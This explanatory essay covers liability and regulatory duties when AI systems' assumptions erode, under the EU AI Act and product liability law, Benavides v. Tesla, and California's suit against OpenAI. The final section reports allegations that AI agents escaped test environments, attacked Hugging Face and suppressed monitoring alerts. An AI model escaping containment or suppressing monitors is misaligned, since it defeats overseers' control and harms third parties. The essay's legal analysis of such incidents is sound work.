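The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, the party that uses the system in its work. As the deployer, the hospital must follow the instructions and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that even correct use may be dangerous, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

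On paper, then, the hospital is responsible for the scanners. But suppose the manual had no page 40, because the maker never realised that the brand of scanner mattered. A hospital that followed the manual in its monitoring would not know to check the scanners. It would still have to keep its data representative, but it could hardly judge whether it was without knowing what the maker trained the software on.

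The provider must also monitor the system. The rule, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 72* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data that "may be provided by deployers". A provider that receives no data from deployers can look for other sources, but the rule doesn't specify how hard it must look. Under a 2026 amendment, the European Commission will offer a voluntary template for monitoring plans instead of a binding one.

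The Act requires a full new assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change to the AI system that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Someone who makes such a change to another company's system takes over the provider's duties, as the European Commission's *Article 25* explains. New scanners are not a substantial modification, because the software stays the same. Erosion usually comes from changes outside the system, which the Act's main trigger for rechecking does not cover.

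*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, gives an example in which even a change to a system does not trigger a new assessment. A hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated as high-risk. A's vendor then releases an update, planned from the start, that makes A more accurate for elderly patients.

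If the update moves 50 patients a year from high to low risk, C will monitor those 50 less closely. C may also receive risk scores outside the range its vendor tested. The update to A is probably not a substantial modification, and B, C and D have not changed, so no vendor has to assess the combination. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible. Only the hospital can see all the systems, but it knows the least about how each one works.

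A provider can also choose how much to cover in its first assessment. CERRE points out that a broad assessment lets the provider make many later changes without a new one. This is reasonable if the provider has tested for those changes, but if it has only listed them, it gets credit for a control that nobody has shown to work.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now stand as follows:

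| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems otherwise stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a maker that lawfully sells one copy before the cutoff date can keep selling identical ones. Tumour software that goes on sale in July 2028 could remain outside the high-risk rules as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design, even if the hospitals using it change a great deal. This gives the maker a small reason not to improve it. Medical-device law still applies and already requires manufacturers to monitor their products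 after sale.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties where a sector's own rules protect people equally well. It moved machinery almost entirely under the machinery regulation, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as reducing the number of AI Act obligations. In such sectors, whether anyone must recheck an assumption will depend on how well the sector's law handles changing conditions.

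### Liability for software that becomes unsafe later

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, while product liability law determines who pays after an injury. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products, so two hospitals that buy copies of the same software a few days apart may fall under different rules.

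A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the matter was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to send updates counts as control. A court also judges the product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, which for software with regular updates may be years after the sale.

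Suppose a patient at the hospital sues because the software missed a tumour on one of the new scanners. The maker can't just argue that the software was fine on the day of sale, because it could have sent an update that handled the new brand or warned about it. Its best argument is that the software isn't defective, because page 40 of the manual told the hospital which scanners to use. The court would weigh the manual against foreseeable use and against the foreseeable effect of other products connected to the software, such as the scanner.

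If the patient wins, the directive makes the maker liable in full even when a third party, such as the hospital, contributed to the harm. The maker can then seek a share from that party under national law. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the sum. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. Without such evidence, a patient could hardly show from a single missed tumour that a model had become less accurate.

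The maker can also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That knowledge now includes whatever emerged while the product was under the maker's control. Member states may refuse this defence.

The directive doesn't order anyone to check for changes, but its rules give the maker a financial reason to do so. How strong that reason is depends on whether victims find out. The software misses ten more tumours a year on the new scanners. If 1 in 50 of those leads to a successful claim of €500,000, the maker can expect to pay €100,000 a year, and a scanner check that costs €20,000 is worthwhile. If only 1 in 500 does, the expected cost is €10,000 a year, and the maker may not bother.

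The directive also has its own period of repose, which ends the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period, but ordinary updates don't, so software that slowly becomes unsafe in its eleventh year would be outside the directive even if its maker still sent updates every month.

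### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to the news site Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

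Autopilot relied on the driver to pay attention, which is an unusually unreliable condition to depend on. Tesla maintained that it had never meant the system to replace a driver's attention. It also said that the driver, McGee, had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla made bold claims when describing the system's features.

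In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

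The verdict fits two of the three principles. McGee, who controlled the condition, carried most of the responsibility, and Tesla, which relied on it, carried the rest, partly because it could foresee that some drivers would look away. McGee knew he wasn't watching the road, so he was not a pure case of Elish's crumple zone, but a verdict that blamed him alone would have ignored Tesla's choice about where Autopilot could operate.

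Two business-friendly groups, the Washington Legal Foundation and the Chamber, filed arguments for Tesla in July 2026. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and a company can behave recklessly and still be the smaller cause. The size of the punitive award, almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation, is easier to attack. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. But if courts never imposed such a duty, a whole industry could rely on drivers being attentive without having to check whether they are.

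Under the new European rule, the driver's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. If a court had found the car defective and set the same compensation, Tesla would have owed all $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The American split leaves victims with the risk that a driver cannot pay. The European rule shifts that risk to the manufacturer, which can insure against it and change the design.

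American law requires carmakers to recall cars once they determine that the cars have a safety defect, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio. But no comparable rule requires carmakers to measure each year whether their customers are still as attentive as the design assumed.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The assumption in this case was that a test environment was isolated, and OpenAI had relied on that isolation, controlled it and gained from it. OpenAI would be responsible under all three principles, so the dispute is mainly about whether it should have known that the isolation might fail.

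*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The most important allegation, described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that change the company's practices.

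In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to stronger safeguards, including more isolated test environments and extra monitoring. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

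OpenAI's reply could help or hurt it. If every lab has the same difficulty, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but a problem known across the industry is also foreseeable. The 80 incidents prove less than they seem to until the court knows when they happened and how serious they were. Ten earlier escapes from the same kind of test environment would be strong evidence of what the company should have expected, while minor incidents, or ones after July, would show little. The complaint also mentions agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, but OpenAI reported that discovery in October, so it may support an order about future conduct more than a finding about July.

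The state makes two claims against OpenAI, and foreseeability matters more for the first. The first is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights the whole community shares. This claim would be weak if nobody could have anticipated the risk. The second, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly about deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its safety and whether that was true.

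The penalties could be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misled customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than either amount.

If the state wins, a court may order OpenAI to check whether its test environments can still contain its newest models, which no statute clearly requires. The order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably take note. It could also discourage developers from keeping records of incidents. Investigators know of the 80 incidents because OpenAI acknowledged them, and a developer that keeps no such records leaves less evidence that it could have foreseen an accident. Negligence law partly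 addresses this problem, since it can hold a company to what a reasonable company would have found out. A court would then have to decide how much checking is reasonable, and without an agreed standard for testing isolation, each side can bring experts who disagree.
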